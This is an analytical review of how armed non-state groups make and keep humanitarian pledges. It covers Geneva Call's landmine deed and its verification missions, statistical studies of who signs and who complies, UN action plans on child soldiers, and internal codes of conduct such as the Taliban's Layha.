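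Geneva Call recorded no violation. It recommended that the MILF add the mine ban to its code of conduct and explain the ban to its fighters, and the MILF agreed to both. Eric David, a Belgian law professor on the team, knew of no earlier fact-finding mission that both a state and the armed group it was fighting had approved and assisted.

### When a government refuses access

An armed group's consent to inspection is of little use if the government controls the roads and visas. The Philippine government's refusal in 2002 left the mission without its technical experts, and its cooperation in 2009 made the second mission possible. Geneva Call needs a government's permission less where the state has collapsed, but fighting can still keep inspectors out, as it often did in southern Somalia.

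Turkey objected when the PKK signed the deed and obstructed verification on its territory. No independent inspection has therefore settled accusations that the PKK lays mines, which the group denies. Inspectors want to rid the country of rebel mines, but admitting them means accepting that the rebels can make promises to outsiders, and an unresolved accusation can be useful to the side that makes it.

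The Free Aceh Movement, which fought for independence from Indonesia until 2005, refused to sign the deed without verification. This is sensible for a group that means to comply. In the signing game, only cheats suffer the consequences of being caught, but where nobody can inspect, an honest signatory may suffer them too because it cannot disprove an accusation. It would then be worse off than a group that had never promised anything. At Geneva Call's meetings, signatories have similarly stressed the need for neutral monitors, especially when the allegation comes from their enemy.

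The UN's monitoring of children in armed conflict faces the same obstacle. The Secretary-General publishes a list of parties that recruit, kill or sexually abuse children. To get off the list, an armed group has to negotiate an action plan with the UN, and the UN needs the government's consent to talk to the group. Bongard and Somer observe that without that consent, a group could apparently stay on the list indefinitely even if it stopped these abuses.

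### How far to trust the record

Bongard and Somer judge the signatories' overall record to be good, but they and the colleague who wrote their Philippine case study worked for Geneva Call and so had an interest in that verdict. They quote Andrew Clapham, a law professor who suggested in 2006 that the deed could become better than the convention at detecting violations. Clapham sat on Geneva Call's board at the time, as they disclose. They also acknowledge that money was short, missions were late, and Geneva Call had limited expertise in fact-finding.

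One conclusive violation among 41 signatories is a good record only if someone looked hard for others. Routine visits did not always include a look at the weapons stores, and only two signatories ever received a verification mission. One of the two had violated the deed, according to its own account of its weapons, and was later suspected again, without proof. Geneva Call chose these two because the allegations against them were serious, so their rate of violation cannot be applied to the other 39. Still, the result shows that close inspection did not simply confirm what the groups reported.

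The count of 41 also includes groups whose pledges were hardly tested. Some dissolved within months of signing and had little opportunity to break the pledge, while others had made peace and had little reason to break it.

Using mines is also much harder to hide than making them in a workshop or buying them, because it leaves craters and casualties. Mary Wareham, a Landmine Monitor researcher whom Bongard and Somer quote, argues that the growing presence of journalists and aid organisations in war zones has made new use much harder to conceal. A signatory is therefore unlikely to have laid mines on a large scale for years without Geneva Call hearing of it, but occasional use and hidden stocks could more easily have gone undetected.

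The record is stronger evidence of cooperation than of compliance. Signatories answered accusations, opened military camps and, in the MILF's case, gave up a type of weapon after losing an argument about it. Inspections cannot establish whether signing led these groups to use fewer mines, because inspectors visited only groups that had signed.

### Mine use and monitoring since 2012

Geneva Call now works on a much wider range of subjects. It was in contact with 186 armed groups and de facto authorities in 2025, according to its annual report for that year, *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts*. Groups in six countries made 15 new written commitments on matters such as famine, access for aid and the environment. At least eight of these, four in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and four in South Sudan, were unilateral declarations rather than signatures of a standard deed.

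Besides its routine monitoring, the organisation carried out nine comprehensive reviews of existing commitments in 2025, which is few compared with the 70 groups and authorities it lists as signatories. It also held eight confidential sessions where it presented armed groups with evidence, some of it from local people. Confidentiality probably makes these conversations franker, but it also means outsiders can't use them to judge whether a particular group keeps its commitments.

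Mine use by armed groups as a whole has spread since Bongard and Somer wrote. In 2010–2011, Landmine Monitor confirmed such use in four countries, the fewest since the yearbook began in 1999. Its 2025 edition found it in 13. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the 2026 edition lists new use by armed groups in 12 countries, from Colombia to Togo, and describes widespread use by both militias and the army in Myanmar. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

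Of the ten countries and territories where groups had signed the deed by 2012, only India and Myanmar are among those 13. Signatories may be keeping their promise, or the deed may just as easily have attracted groups in places where mines were going out of use anyway. A count of countries cannot show which explanation is right or which groups in India and Myanmar laid the mines.

Governments have also made some of the worst-affected places harder to reach. Colombian law prohibits direct contact with armed groups, and Geneva Call had still not obtained an exemption in 2025, so it trains villagers to protect themselves and negotiate. Authorities in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso increasingly treat contact with armed groups as a crime, so Geneva Call runs its work in those countries from Senegal, partly through intermediaries. Colombia and these three countries are all on the 2026 list of new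 mine use. If monitors reported nothing about a group in such a place, readers could infer very little about its conduct.

### States that left the Ottawa Convention

The convention has also lost members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave. According to the United Nations, they cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) notes that all five withdrawals had taken effect by November 2026, the first in the treaty's history to do so. Three countries joined over roughly the same period, and the convention now has 162 members, down from 166 a year earlier.

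The five countries left lawfully, because the convention lets any member withdraw on six months' notice. A member that is in an armed conflict when the notice expires stays bound until the conflict ends. The landmine deed has no such provision, so a group that wants to use mines again must either violate its pledge or publicly renounce it. Although the five countries had accepted the ban through a formal treaty, they gave it up after a neighbour that had never accepted it went to war.

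Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already fighting. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, a step Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. By then there were growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, and the United States had announced two deliveries of them in late 2024. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines.

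Landmine Monitor described other members' public response to the withdrawals, the suspension and a separate accusation that Cambodia had used mines as "relatively muted". This matters for theories that rest on reputation, because five governments openly dropped a promise and the other members said little.

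## Statistical studies of who signs and who complies

The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) had already stopped using mines when it signed the landmine deed in October 2001. Counting its conduct after 2001 as a success for the deed would credit the signature for an earlier decision. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare groups that signed with groups that did not, and adjust for how the two already differed.

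Signing a pledge can affect the enemy's conduct even if the signer's own stays the same, and a study that looks only at the signer would miss this effect. Sudan's government joined the Ottawa Convention in October 2003. Geneva Call's *Armed Non State Actors and Landmines* (2023) reports that senior officials would not have felt able to do so if the rebel SPLM/A had not already made its own pledge on landmines.

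### Groups and governments in pairs

Gleditsch and colleagues tested their signing game with data on real wars. They paired each armed group in about 20 countries where Geneva Call was active with the government it fought, and followed the pairs year by year until 2009. They included a group once it had fought in a conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year, provided it was politically active and had an armed wing. They took their data on mine use from a database kept by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, because Geneva Call had not inspected groups regularly enough to supply yearly figures.

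The main model of groups' mine use has 266 yearly observations, but this count overstates the amount of evidence because the same groups appear year after year. Only 13 of the pairs include a group that signed, although 41 groups had signed by 2009. Some signatories, usually small organisations and splinter groups, are missing because the standard list of civil wars does not include them.

### An effect that appears only after correction

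Gleditsch and colleagues first compared signers with non-signers, allowing for the group's size, its control of territory, whether fighting was under way and whether the government had joined the convention. Signing made no visible difference to mine use. The coefficient for the link between the two was 0.042, where a positive number means more mine use, and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.305. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from zero.

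They then modelled the decision to sign together with mine use. The coefficient for signing fell to −1.015 (standard error 0.466), a statistically significant reduction in mine use. For a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of using mines in a given year, signing would lower that chance to about 16%. The 95% range is 3% to 46%, so signing may have almost ended mine use among these groups or barely reduced it.

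Correcting for selection can make the deed look more effective if the groups that sign would otherwise have used mines more often than those that do not. Suppose signers would have used mines in 60% of years without the deed, while non-signers use them in 40%. If signing lowers the signers' rate to 40%, signers and non-signers end up with the same rate, and a simple comparison shows no effect.

The SPLM/A is an example of the opposite problem. It gave up mines before it signed, and such cases make the deed look more effective than it is. The corrected estimate implies that signers were on the whole more inclined to use mines than their size, territory and circumstances would suggest. That is plausible, because Geneva Call mostly approached groups that had used mines.

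### What the correction assumes

Nobody can observe how often signers would have used mines if they had not signed, so the correction infers it from three equations estimated together. They predict whether the government has joined the convention, whether the group has signed the deed, and whether the group uses mines. If groups that were more willing to sign than predicted also use mines more often than predicted, some unmeasured trait may influence both. The model tries to remove that trait's influence from its estimate of the effect of signing.

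The estimated correlation between the two unexplained parts is strong here, at about 0.77, but it is imprecise, and its 95% range just includes zero. The data therefore only weakly support the adjustment that changes the estimated effect from zero to large.

The method works best when something affects a group's decision to sign but has no direct effect on its mine use. Gleditsch and colleagues include the government's earlier mine use in the signing equation and leave it out of the mine-use equation. That omission is hard to defend, because rebels may well lay mines in response to the army's mines. The signing equation also includes whether the group was a signatory a year earlier. No group had withdrawn from the deed, so the previous year's status largely determines the current one. They acknowledge that the result mixes the decision to sign with remaining a signatory.

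They repeated the analysis without Somalia, and again with only the groups that Geneva Call had contacted. The main findings mostly held, with occasional exceptions in the smallest samples. These checks help address the concern that one unusual country accounts for the result, but they rely on the same assumptions as the main model.

The measure of mine use counts all improvised explosive devices, including remote-controlled bombs, which the deed allows. A signatory that replaced its tripwires with remote-controlled bombs would keep its promise and still count as a mine user, so the deed's true effect could be larger than the estimate. But a group that used fewer bombs of every kind because its war was winding down would look as if it were complying. The model's only control for this is whether the conflict killed at least 25 people that year, which does not distinguish a skirmish from a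 major offensive.

Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, a summary for people who work on conflict, presents the study as evidence against the adage that armed groups understand only force. The adage may well be wrong, but 13 signings and a correction this sensitive to its assumptions are weak evidence against it. The study is better read as showing that the simple comparison, which found no effect, is also unreliable.

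### Governments that joined the treaty

Gleditsch and colleagues applied the same method to governments. In the simple comparison, governments that had joined the Ottawa Convention used mines less (coefficient −0.647, standard error 0.230). When Gleditsch and colleagues also modeled the decision to join, the result was no longer statistically significant, and they conclude that the treaty's apparent effect disappears.

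That wording is too strong. The corrected coefficient is −0.547, only about 15% smaller than before, but the standard error nearly doubled to 0.440. The data are consistent with the treaty having had a considerable effect or none. Selection clearly played some part, because governments that had used mines in the past were less likely to join.

The results also give little support to the idea that reputation drives governments. Democracies were no more likely than other governments to join the convention and used mines more often, even though elected leaders should have more to fear from public disapproval of mines. A group's signature had no measurable effect on its government's mine use, so if the SPLM/A's pledge changed what Sudan's army did, that was not a general pattern in these data.

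### Little sign of reciprocity

Armed groups used mines more where their government had joined the convention. The coefficient was 0.507 in the simple comparison and 0.804 after the correction, and both were statistically significant. If groups restrained themselves in return for their enemy's restraint, they should have used mines less where the government had joined.

The signing game can explain why groups seldom sign after their government has joined, since they already benefit if the army gives up its mines. In the 56 pairs where the government had joined first, two groups signed, compared with 11 in the 126 pairs where it had not. The game does not explain why the groups that stayed out would lay more mines than groups whose government had never joined. Perhaps governments are more willing to join when the rebels are doing most of the mine-laying, because they give up little and gain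 an argument against their enemy. Colombia may be an example, since its government joined in 2000 and in 2010 its president was still appealing to FARC to stop using mines.

Jo and Thomson (2013), in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, studied whether governments and rebels in 103 civil conflicts between 1991 and 2006 let the ICRC visit the people they detained. They found little evidence that one side's decision to grant access influenced the other's, even though reciprocity should be easiest to find in the treatment of prisoners. They call their test very rough, since both sides may open their prisons at once as part of a ceasefire or peace process, but they found no significant pattern of simultaneous openings either.

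### Strength and the decision to sign

Strong groups promise restraint more often than weak ones. In *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, Konaev and Fazal (2018) report that strong secessionist groups in their statistical study were almost 60% more likely to sign the landmine deed than weak ones, and also more likely to sign than groups with other aims. All secessionists want international recognition, but mines are cheap and easy to get, and a weak group may have nothing to replace them with. A group with a sizeable army and better weapons can do without them.

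A relative increase of 60% could be a rise from 5% to 8% or from 25% to 40%, so it does not establish how common signing is. It also does not establish that strong secessionists sign only to win recognition, a hope that Konaev and Fazal expect to end in disappointment. They point to money as a more practical reward, because Geneva Call belongs to a network that helps direct funds to mine clearance and victims. This matters a great deal in places such as Iraqi Kurdistan.

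*Weapon of the Weak?* (Jo, Alley and colleagues, 2017) examined declarations, agreements and internal codes of every kind, not only those on landmines. Of 372 rebel groups active between 1974 and 2011, 55 (15%) had made some commitment to international law. Militarily strong groups and groups approaching peace talks were more likely to have made one.

Jo and colleagues argue that strong groups are more likely to make pledges partly because they have staff who can draft documents and meet diplomats, and because they can look moderate at little risk. They add that a strong group may also promise more readily because it expects to be able to break the promise when that suits it. A weak group that commits itself may be taking a bigger risk. Strength could therefore make a pledge more likely without making it more reliable.

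The later, published version, *Signaling restraint* (Jo, Alley and colleagues, 2021), reports that about 20% of groups had made a commitment. It places more weight on contact with the outside world. Groups with non-military support from abroad and a clear organisational structure were more likely to commit, especially near peace negotiations.

Contact matters partly because outsiders often help to write the documents. Jo and Niehaus (2018), in *Through Rebel Eyes*, examined roughly 500 pledges that Geneva Call had collected from some 170 groups, and saw the influence of international organisations in about 70% of the pledges. The collection also favours large, well-organised groups, whose statements are easier to find. Obscure groups with no contact with foreign aid workers are unlikely to appear in it, however their fighters behave.

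Commitment varies more sharply with religious ideology. Jo and Niehaus found that only 4 of 56 Islamist groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2012 had made any commitment to humanitarian law. Among the 35 groups they class as jihadist, only the Taliban had. Some of the others rejected the laws of war as Western, and some may have been too weak or too little known to issue statements.

### When signing and restraint diverge

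A trait that makes an armed group more likely to sign a pledge against mines may also make it less likely to use them afterwards. Gleditsch and colleagues argued that mines are most useful to groups with territory to defend and least useful to large groups, which have other ways of fighting. They therefore expected groups with territory to sign less often and lay more mines, and large groups to sign more often and lay fewer.

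As predicted, groups that held territory were less likely to sign the deed, and larger groups were more likely to sign. But groups with territory also used mines less (coefficient −0.413, standard error 0.180). Larger groups seem to have used mines slightly more, although the evidence for this is weaker. The manuscript describes both mine-use results as having the expected signs, which contradicts its own reasoning. Using the traits that predict signing to identify trustworthy groups would favour large groups without territory, which these estimates associate with more mine use.

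Groups were less likely to be signatories in years of active fighting, when they were more likely to use mines. Together with Jo and colleagues' finding about peace talks, this suggests that many groups promise restraint when they expect to need their weapons less. If so, a group's compliance in the years after it signs is weak evidence that it would keep its pledge during a new offensive.

### Pledges about children

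The UN negotiates action plans with parties on the Secretary-General's list. In these plans, armed groups agree to release the children in their ranks, check the age of recruits and admit monitors. Only listed parties negotiate them, so every signer starts with a bad record. A group like the SPLM/A in 2001, which had already given up the practice in question, would have no reason to be on the list.

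Jo and Yi (2023), in *When do rebels sign agreements with the United Nations?*, examined 136 rebel groups active between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 120 had used child soldiers at some point, and ten signed an action plan. Four of the ten were in Ivory Coast and signed in 2005. Three were in Sudan, and one each was in the Central African Republic, Nepal and the Philippines.

Jo and Yi find that the government's position matters as well as the group's. They rate governments from 0 to 3 on political insecurity, using signs such as coups and rapid changes of leader. Groups that faced an insecure government were more likely to sign. A secure government can safely keep the UN away from its enemies, while an insecure one may accept outside help as a last resort. The insecure government also gains militarily if the rebels send their youngest fighters home.

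Groups that controlled territory were also more likely to sign an action plan, whereas Gleditsch and colleagues found them less likely to sign the landmine deed. The two findings are compatible because giving up mines makes territory harder to hold, while giving up child soldiers reduces a group's manpower but may please the families who live under its rule. Territory also gives the UN a fixed place to find the group's leaders. Jo and Yi found a similar result when they combined territorial control with the provision of schools and health care.

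The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In Jo and Yi's first model, one extra point of government insecurity multiplies the odds of signing by about 42. With different controls, the figure is more than 100,000. No political condition has an effect that large. Estimates vary this widely when a model is fitted to very few signings, and here there were ten, four of them in the same country and year.

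A case comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Humanitarian rebels?*, Jo, Yi and Barrett traced the UN's dealings with three armed groups in the Philippines and concluded that groups that governed civilians and sought their approval were more willing to accept outside involvement.

Government insecurity is a poor tool for isolating the effect of a pledge. It can lead to UN access whatever the rebels are like, but a weak government also changes the war. Rebels who face a crumbling army may need fewer recruits, or may be competing with several other groups for them. A difference in child recruitment between countries with weak and strong governments would therefore not show what the plans had achieved.

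Jo and Yi explain who signs, but their model does not measure how many children the signers later recruited. The United Nations counts 38 action plans, 27 with armed groups and 11 with government forces, and says that 12 parties, just under a third, have fully complied. UN staff must confirm that a party has carried out its entire plan, which is a much more demanding standard than the absence of a proven violation. Some of the other plans are recent, and the tally has no comparison group. A party that has not finished its plan may still have released many children it would otherwise have kept.

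### Conduct with or without a pledge

Other studies look at which groups behave better, whether or not they have signed anything. In *Compliant Rebels*, Jo examines three kinds of conduct by groups active between 1989 and 2009: killing civilians, using child soldiers and giving the ICRC access to detainees. Jo concludes that the theory of legitimacy-seeking holds on the whole.

The apparent level of compliance depends on the measure. Jo estimates that about 60 of 300 groups, or one in five, still use child soldiers. In Jo and Yi's data, nearly nine in ten groups had a history of using them. The first figure counts use at one time and the second counts any use on record, so a group that recruited children years ago and then stopped would look compliant only by the first.

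Most rebel groups in Jo's data never let the ICRC monitor their detention centres, but the exact share is unclear. Jo writes that 30% did at some point, while the accompanying note gives 47 groups out of 251, which is 19%.

Jo and Thomson identify four traits that made access more likely: a legal political wing, reliance on domestic support, control of territory and support from abroad. All four fit the theory that groups restrain themselves when they need approval. But the ICRC's reports often do not mention whether a group granted access, and Jo and Thomson counted those cases as refusals. When they used only the cases with clear information, a political wing remained a consistent predictor, the evidence for control of territory became weak, and support from abroad no longer predicted access.

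They prefer the first analysis because strong groups are more likely to appear in the reports, so leaving out the missing cases distorts the sample. That objection is fair, but it does not show that every missing case was a refusal. Their finding about political wings is the safest because it does not depend on how missing cases are treated. Access is also a limited measure of compliance, since a group that lets visitors into its prison has accepted scrutiny but may still treat prisoners badly between visits.

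Jessica Stanton's 2016 research, cited by Jo and Yi, found that armed groups with a broad, inclusive social base were less likely to kill civilians than groups with a narrow one. This fits Heffes's point that a group can win favour with one community at another's expense.

The political scientist Beth Elise Whitaker and co-authors found that armed groups that earned money from natural resources recruited children by force more extensively than other groups did. Their data excluded children who volunteered. The finding is what Fazal's account of groups that need civilians less would suggest.

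Armed groups' aims also seem to matter. Konaev and Fazal write that secessionists are less likely than other groups to target civilians or recruit children, and more likely to let the ICRC visit detainees, which agrees with Fazal's theory of war aims. But secessionists are also more willing to sign pledges, so a comparison that ignored aims could attribute to the pledge restraint that they would have shown anyway.

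### Predictors of signing and of compliance

The table compares the predictors of signing with those of compliance. Most results in the last column describe compliance with humanitarian rules among armed groups in general, including groups that never signed a pledge. A dash means none of these studies gives a clear result.

| Predictor | Signing a pledge | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size or military strength | More likely in Gleditsch and colleagues, Jo and colleagues (2017) and, among secessionists, Konaev and Fazal | Possibly more mine use in Gleditsch and colleagues |
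| Control of territory | Less likely for mines in Gleditsch and colleagues; more likely for children in Jo and Yi | Less mine use in Gleditsch and colleagues; more access to detainees in Jo and Thomson, but not robust |
| Secessionist aim | More likely for strong groups in Konaev and Fazal | Better on civilians, children and detainees, according to Konaev and Fazal |
| Legal political wing | – | More access to detainees in Jo and Thomson |
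| Broad social base | – | Fewer killings of civilians in Stanton |
| Support from abroad | More likely if non-military in Jo and colleagues (2021) | More access to detainees in Jo and Thomson, but not robust |
| Income from natural resources | – | More forced recruitment of children in Whitaker |
| Islamist platform | Rare in Jo and Niehaus, 4 of 56 groups | – |
| Peace talks | More likely in both versions of the study by Jo and colleagues | – |
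| Active fighting | Less likely in Gleditsch and colleagues | More mine use in Gleditsch and colleagues |
| Insecure government | More likely for children in Jo and Yi | – |
| Government in the Ottawa Convention | Rare in Gleditsch and colleagues, 2 of 56 pairs | More mine use in Gleditsch and colleagues |
| Having signed the landmine deed | – | Less mine use in Gleditsch and colleagues, but only after the correction for selection |

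## Codes of conduct and field research inside armed groups

An armed group's leaders sign its pledges, but a fighter at a checkpoint decides whether to rob the next car. Statistical studies usually treat the group as a single actor that decides both whether to sign and whether to comply. Leaders try to influence fighters' behavior through rules, training, orders and punishment. Researchers have studied these methods by collecting groups' internal documents and interviewing the people who were supposed to follow the rules.

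### What codes contain and why leaders issue them

Bangerter, who worked for the ICRC for ten years and met members of about 60 armed groups, found that more than 30 groups had used codes of conduct. Most codes are short, with 5 to 22 rules, about as many as those of state armies, because even recruits with little schooling have to learn them by heart. They cover matters such as obedience, treason, looting, the treatment of prisoners and sexual violence. For the master's thesis *Analysing Non-State Armed Groups' Internal Communications* (2021), van Galen compared a wider range of documents with humanitarian law and found broad support for sparing civilians, not looting, treating prisoners humanely, and having rules on landmines and child soldiers.

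Leaders often write a code to correct behaviour that is already causing trouble, so a ban on looting usually means that fighters loot. Mao Zedong's army drew up its "Three Main Rules of Discipline and Eight Points for Attention" in 1928, and Maoist groups elsewhere later copied them. Six of the eleven rules concern taking other people's property. The Ugandan rebel leader Yoweri Museveni drafted a code in 1981, and his group adopted it after meetings where its leaders criticised fighters' abuses.

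Bangerter argues that it makes little difference whether leaders adopt a code out of self-interest or conviction, provided they respect and enforce it. This is plausible only while following the code still benefits the leaders who adopted it out of self-interest.

Codes seldom mention particular weapons. The Chin National Front in Myanmar forbade mines in its code only where they might harm civilians, a much weaker rule than the one in the landmine deed. Bangerter thinks such rules fit better in standing orders, which leaders can make more detailed and change more easily. The MILF in the Philippines agreed to add the mine ban to its code, but it also has separate regulations on mines, which may matter more to the fighters who handle explosives.

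### The same code in Sierra Leone and Nepal

Two groups that adopted Mao's rules behaved very differently. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone committed 60.5% of the 40,242 violations that the country's truth commission recorded. Many of its former fighters had never heard of the rules, and those who had were also supposed to follow at least three other lists of rules.

Junior RUF fighters who disobeyed an order risked a beating or death, but commanders consistently punished abuses against civilians only where they controlled the area and wanted the population's loyalty. Commanders also ordered abuses. In 1998 they told retreating fighters to loot in place of wages, in what became known as "Operation Pay Yourself". Bangerter cites a survey of former fighters in which 87% said the RUF had abducted them and only 9% said they had joined because they supported its ideas.

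In Nepal, the Maoist People's Liberation Army made its rules of conduct part of its routine. Political commissars explained them to fighters and reported commanders who broke them. Before an attack, commanders briefed their troops on the plan, sometimes using a sand model of the target, and on how to treat prisoners and private property. Looting by individual fighters was almost unknown, and reports of sexual violence were very rare. But in June 2005 Maoists bombed a bus in Madi, killing nearly 40 civilians and several soldiers. Their leader, Prachanda, later said the party had expelled those responsible and reported the punishments to the UN.

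Nepal's human rights commission received 197 complaints against the Maoists in 2004 and 747 against state forces. Bangerter treats the Maoists' share of all complaints, about 18%, as a sign that their efforts worked. But that share would also have fallen if the government's forces had behaved worse.

A fighter could also follow the code and still commit serious violations of humanitarian law. The rules protected "the people", a political category that excluded informers and class enemies, and the Maoists openly killed both. They did not mention child recruitment, which the Maoists practised.

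The comparison shows that adopting a code of conduct achieves little by itself. Bangerter chose the two groups for their contrast, and they differed in recruitment, ideology, training and punishment, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most.

In interviews in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two former corporals in one rebel group said the only rule they followed was to obey their superiors. Former fighters in another group said its members were punished severely for stealing without permission and even more severely for refusing an order to steal.

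### The Taliban's Layha

The Taliban governed most of Afghanistan until 2001, then fought the new government and the foreign troops that supported it. They issued a code called the Layha in 2006 and replaced it in 2009 and again in 2010. It grew from 30 rules to 67 and then 85, although Munir, a law professor in Islamabad, counts 39 in the first version. In *The Layha*, Clark (2011) describes the code as both a rule book and an aspirational document that projects the image of a rule-bound jihad and something close to a state. According to Clark, the leaders wanted to rein in some prominent commanders, restore the movement's reputation for security and justice, and manage the territory it was gaining.

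Most of the Layha concerns the duties of commanders and officials. In 2009 the Taliban added six short rules for all members to the booklet's back cover, and Bangerter regards these as the group's actual code of conduct.

The 2010 version of the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan's code, which the ICRC translated as *The Layha For Mujahids*, contains protections for civilians. Fighters must do their utmost to avoid killing or injuring "common people", and those who are careless face punishment. Suicide bombers may attack only important targets, must take particular care to spare civilians, and normally need permission from the provincial leadership. Fighters who want to search a house need the district leader's permission and must bring the village imam and two elders. The Layha also bans kidnapping for ransom, mutilation and forced confessions.

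It also sets up a system of supervision. Each province has a commission of at least five members, which must instruct fighters in obedience and morals once a month and monitor their conduct. If a fighter harms civilians, his superior has to correct him or report the case upwards, and the leadership can expel him.

Commanders have more protection than ordinary fighters. A provincial commission can expel a fighter with the governor's consent, but a squad leader's case goes to the national military commission, which first advises and warns him. Only the top leadership can then remove him, and he may get a post back if he repents.

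Several articles also strengthen central control. They forbid anyone to form a new squad without the leadership's permission, require self-organised squads to join larger ones or give up their weapons, and ban independent fronts. This fits Bangerter's view that a code can help build a chain of command as well as depend on one.

### Where the Layha breaks the law

Common Article 3 forbids killing anyone who has been captured, except after a proper trial. The Layha lets a provincial judge order the execution of captured Afghan soldiers and police, and lets the Taliban's leader or his deputy decide whether to execute a captured foreign soldier. It also allows fighters who come under threat while moving prisoners to kill government officials and anyone they captured in battle, but not prisoners whose identity is in doubt, even if that means leaving them behind.

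The Layha also orders the killing of people who drive supplies for the enemy or build its bases. A fuel truck on its way to an army base may be a lawful target, but its driver is normally a civilian, and killing him after capture is plainly unlawful. Munir (2011), in *The Layha for the Mujahideen*, traces how the Taliban hardened this rule:

| Version | Drivers and contractors in captivity |
|---|---|
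| 2006 | Beating or imprisonment, then exchange, ransom or another punishment short of death |
| 2009 | Exchange, release or discretionary punishment; execution only if the leader or his deputy approved |
| 2010 | Death, once a judge was satisfied that they did such work |

In 2006 the code allowed fighters to kill such people only if they could not capture them, but by 2010 it allowed killing them on the spot. A fighter who burned a truck and shot a driver he could have captured would have broken the first version of the code but obeyed the third. Anyone who measured compliance only against the current text would record an improvement, even though the conduct was the same.

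A suicide bomber who poses as a civilian to get close to soldiers commits perfidy, the unlawful abuse of an enemy's trust. Such attacks give soldiers reason to suspect every civilian who approaches them.

The Layha does not mention international humanitarian law. The Taliban present it as based on Islamic law, but Munir argues that many of its rules have little basis there. He cites the Prophet Muhammad's order not to kill women, children or servants, and he counts drivers and contractors as servants. He also concludes that Islamic law never allows executing prisoners simply for being prisoners. He acknowledges that Muslim jurists have disagreed about prisoners, so the Taliban could find some authority for their view. Even so, a Taliban judge may take an objection based on Islamic law more seriously than one based on the Geneva Conventions.

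### Whether the rules reached the fighters

According to an account that Clark quotes, senior Taliban sent the Layha to mid-level commanders, who described it to junior commanders, who then told the fighters. Many of the junior commanders and fighters could not read, and the content changed "a lot" as it was passed down. The same account says that fighters who knew the rules would obey them because they came from the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar.

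The Taliban's organisation later became more coherent. ODI, a research institute in London, interviewed more than 160 Taliban fighters, officials and civilians about life under Taliban rule. It found clear chains of command from the leadership in Pakistan down to Afghan villages. A paper in Peaceworks, a series published by the United States Institute of Peace, found that influence also ran upward, with commanders and mullahs helping to shape policy on civilians. But a working hierarchy is not evidence that the Taliban punished fighters for harming civilians, and neither the code nor these interviews show how often they did.

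Competition gave the leaders another reason to issue rules. The Middle East Institute (2019) reports that the Afghan Taliban, the Pakistani Taliban and al-Qaeda's South Asian branch all issued new guidelines in 2017–18, partly to distance themselves from the brutality of Islamic State. A rival's atrocities can thus encourage restraint. Eritrean rebels similarly tried to look better than the Ethiopian government. The guidelines are weaker evidence of how the groups behaved, since publishing rules is an easy way to look different from a rival.

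### Orders or values

Two large ICRC studies disagree in part about what restrains fighters. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, drew on surveys in war-affected countries and on interviews with fighters from Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and Congo-Brazzaville. Most fighters endorsed humanitarian principles in general but justified exceptions, for example because the enemy had done worse or a superior had given an order. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that appeals to conscience achieve little, and that training, strict orders and effective punishment work better.

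*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) gives values a larger role. It draws on surveys of soldiers in the Australian and Philippine armies and on studies of FARC in Colombia, armed groups in Mali and armed cattle-keepers in South Sudan. It agrees that training and law matter, but finds that restraint is more durable when fighters see it as part of who they are.

The two conclusions may apply to different situations. Orders and punishment can restrain fighters when their commander wants restraint. When he orders them to steal, as in the Congolese interviews, or cannot see what they are doing, only their own values can restrain them. But an individual who refuses such an order may suffer severely for it, so values probably protect civilians better when the whole unit shares them.

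Amelia Hoover Green examined how groups instil such values in *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018). The dilemma is that a commander needs people who will kill on command but not kill, rape or steal on their own account. Punishment helps only when someone finds out about the abuse, but political education, which teaches fighters why they are fighting and what kinds of violence serve the cause, can work even when no one is watching. Hoover Green interviewed former fighters from both sides of El Salvador's civil war and compared their accounts with records of violence. Stronger political education was associated with a narrower range of abuses, especially in the rebel FMLN.

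The FMLN also depended heavily on civilians, which could explain both its restraint and its investment in education. The content of the lessons matters too. RUF recruits learned that people who did not support the revolution were enemies, so more of that teaching would probably not have made them gentler.

### Who has influence in different kinds of group

*The Roots of Restraint in War* also finds that who can influence fighters depends on a group's structure. In a centralised group such as FARC, leaders set doctrine and written rules and pass them down a hierarchy, so an outsider who persuades the leadership can affect thousands of fighters.

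Decentralised groups, such as many of those in Mali, are loose alliances of small units. Each commander has much more freedom, and units change sides. A promise by the alliance's nominal leader may mean little to these commanders, so outsiders have to deal with them individually and with the religious or business figures they listen to.

Community-based groups, such as South Sudan's cattle-keepers, take up arms to defend their herds or neighbours and then go home. They have few formal ranks or written rules. Elders, spiritual leaders, relatives and friends of the same age shape what they consider acceptable. In general, the less centralised a group is, the more of the influence on its members comes from outside the group.

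Geneva Call requires a working chain of command, which suits centralised groups but rules out many community-based ones. Their restraint may be just as real, but they have no leader who could sign for it. The record of the landmine deed therefore comes mainly from centralised groups and is weak evidence of whether a pledge would work elsewhere.

An armed group's structure can also change during a war. In *Civil War Paths*, Shesterinina, Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues summarise several years of fieldwork in Colombia, Lebanon, Nepal and South Sudan. They observe that small insurgent groups at first limit their violence because they need local help, but can turn into brutal armies once they gain new resources. In work published in 2025, they write that mid-level commanders may interpret, reshape or obstruct instructions as well as pass them on.

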